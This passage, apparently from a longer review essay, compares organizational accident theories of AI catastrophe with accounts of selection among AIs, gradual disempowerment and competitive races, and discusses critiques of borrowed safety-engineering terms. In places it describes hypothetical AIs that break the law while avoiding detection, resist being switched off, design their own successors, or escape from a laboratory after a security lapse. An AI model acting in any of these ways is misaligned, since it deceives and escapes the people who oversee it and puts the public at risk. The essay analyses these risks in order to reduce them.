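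The criticism is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that coordinated resistance might fail because companies that profit from replacing people would use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion. Still, neither account covers successful resistance in much detail. The accident theories do better here, because researchers have studied how organizations notice trouble and correct it. OpenAI's decision to pause some training is a recent example of feedback that slows AI development, though it came only after the Hugging Face breach.

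### Natural selection among AIs

Such corrections might not last if competition favors selfish AIs, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect in the overview. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues at greater length that even if some developers build AIs that put people first, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. He also describes a happier but, in his view, highly improbable case in which a single laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and its trustworthy researchers shape nearly every such system in the world.

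In the darker story, companies check their AIs' work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to make corrections, they remove the checks to save money. AIs become part of power grids and financial systems, which makes them hard to switch off, and they begin to design their own successors. Evolution is usually slow because generations are long, but Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

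Removing the checks is a clear example of drift into failure. In Dekker's account, a company that notices the drift and restores the checks becomes safer, whereas in Hendrycks's account it loses business to a company that hasn't restored them, and the less careful company's AIs are the ones that spread. Better management at one company would therefore achieve little. Hendrycks recommends working on the AIs' own motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

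Whether this happens depends on which AIs have the advantage. Suppose 1% of AI agents follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" and the rest never break the law. If the first kind spreads 10% more than the others in each generation, it will make up about 54% of all agents after 50 generations. If customers and regulators make it spread 10% less instead, it will make up only about one agent in 20,000. Faster AI generations bring either result sooner, but they don't determine which one occurs.

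Aviation suggests that careful companies can succeed under competition. Airlines compete hard, yet the industry has become very safe because regulators hold every airline to the same rules and passengers avoid those that crash. Customers can't avoid an AI if they never hear about its misconduct. Accident investigation can help by exposing that misconduct, so the accident theories support a remedy that the evolutionary argument needs.

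### The case for a distinct theory

The accident theories explain better than the rival accounts why one AI developer would be more dangerous than another with the same technology and competitors. They attribute the difference to causes such as a manager cutting the testing budget, an engineer lacking the authority to stop a run, or a warning never reaching the right department. These causes can be spread across several organizations, so that no one person or AI is responsible for the outcome.

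A catastrophe can also happen without a hostile actor or an AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues describe laboratories that might deliberately train a harmful AI to learn how dangerous it could be, much as some virologists make viruses more infectious to study them. A laboratory might even do this to improve safety. Its researchers might find abilities far more dangerous than they expected, and then lose control of a copy through an ordinary security lapse.

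The borrowed theories support some measures that rival accounts don't emphasize, such as confidential reports of near misses and the removal of safeguards that make a system harder to understand. In the overview's discussion of organizations, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that companies measure safety and general capability separately, and count research as safety work only if it improves safety relative to capability. Training an assistant to satisfy its users, for example, makes it less offensive but may also make it more capable, since users like clever assistants. A company that didn't measure both could increase the danger while believing it was reducing it.

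That is an organizational failure that could have enormous consequences, and neither hostility nor indifference is needed to explain it. But someone who thought only about superintelligence would probably still want the measurements. The measurements are useful evidence for the accident theories mainly because a company might have them and ignore them.

### The case against

The accident theories don't by themselves explain how a loss could become permanent. In the story of the virus-like research, a leaked AI could be impossible to recall. The leak would become a permanent catastrophe only if the AI acted against people, which would make it a rogue AI, or if somebody used it as a weapon, which would be malicious use.

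The overview contains one example of an accident that could have ended humanity by itself. Before the first nuclear test, a Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought the calculation was probably wrong, but the team was still debating it on the day of the test. If it had been right, ordinary misjudgment would have been enough to kill everyone. Even in this case, accident theory would explain only why the team went ahead with the test, because the loss would have been permanent for physical reasons.

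Competition also appears in all three main examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give of how the risks combine. In the first, as in the textbook's example, a race leads to a leak. In the second, a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake progress in capabilities for progress in safety, and they release an AI that nobody can control. In the third, an arms race makes a loss of control deadlier. These examples fit the overview's judgment that failing to stop a race is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

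Other researchers give accidents a smaller role. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and classifies accidents as a "risk amplifier", which makes every other risk more likely and more severe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a war to stop a rival from building AI, Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms, and gradual disempowerment. They cite the Center for AI Safety's overview for a related list, but their own list does not include organizational accidents.

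These lists are weaker evidence than they look. Grey and Segerie also classify races as amplifiers, although CAIS treats the race as a separate source of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum selected risks that a race to build AI would increase, and they don't argue that accidents belong elsewhere. An amplifier can also matter more than the risk it amplifies, as might be true of weak security in the textbook's leak example.

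Requiring a mechanism for permanent loss may also be too strict, because competition, which CAIS considers the most dangerous of its four sources of risk, would fail the same test. An arms race becomes an existential risk only through the weapons or AIs it produces. The accident theories require far fewer additional assumptions to explain a catastrophe that kills a million people and leaves everyone else able to rebuild. Neglect alone could cause a hospital network or a power grid to fail on that scale, if enough people depended on it.

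### Borrowed terms without the standards

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticizes AI safety work for borrowing the terms of safety engineering without the standards that give them meaning. Her criticism would apply even if the theories were distinct. It concerns rigor, whereas Dobbe objected that researchers pay too little attention to institutions and affected people.

Aviation engineers who set a limit on catastrophic failures have methods for showing that a design meets it, but the CAIS textbook gives no such method for its 0.01% goal. Hendrycks also assumed, rather than measured, how much each of the textbook's three layers of defense would stop. Nuclear engineers have to defend any claim that two safeguards are independent, while an AI company can describe its safeguards as defense in depth without testing whether they fail together.

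The best reply is that AI researchers can't simply adopt safety engineering's standards along with its terms, because an AI model has no separate parts to test and people use it for purposes its developer never considered. If researchers avoided the terms until they could meet the standards, companies would lose useful ideas without becoming more rigorous. The overview is an introduction for a wide audience, and a reader can learn to look for more than one safeguard without knowing the exact failure rate of each.

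CAIS also borrowed at least one of the standards of safety engineering, which usually makes developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to provide positive evidence of safety, including predictions of what a model will be able to do, plans for monitoring and security, and proof that the company makes its decisions soundly. But they don't say how strong the evidence must be or who should judge it, and the requirement means little if a company can decide for itself whether its evidence is enough.

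The reply is more convincing for a textbook than for a company that advertises its safety, because the company can profit from the trust that nuclear and aviation engineers earned by meeting strict requirements. The overview warns of a similar problem, "safetywashing", which means exaggerating how much a safety measure achieves. If a company claims several layers of defense, a regulator could discourage safetywashing by asking how often an attack that gets past one layer also gets past the next.
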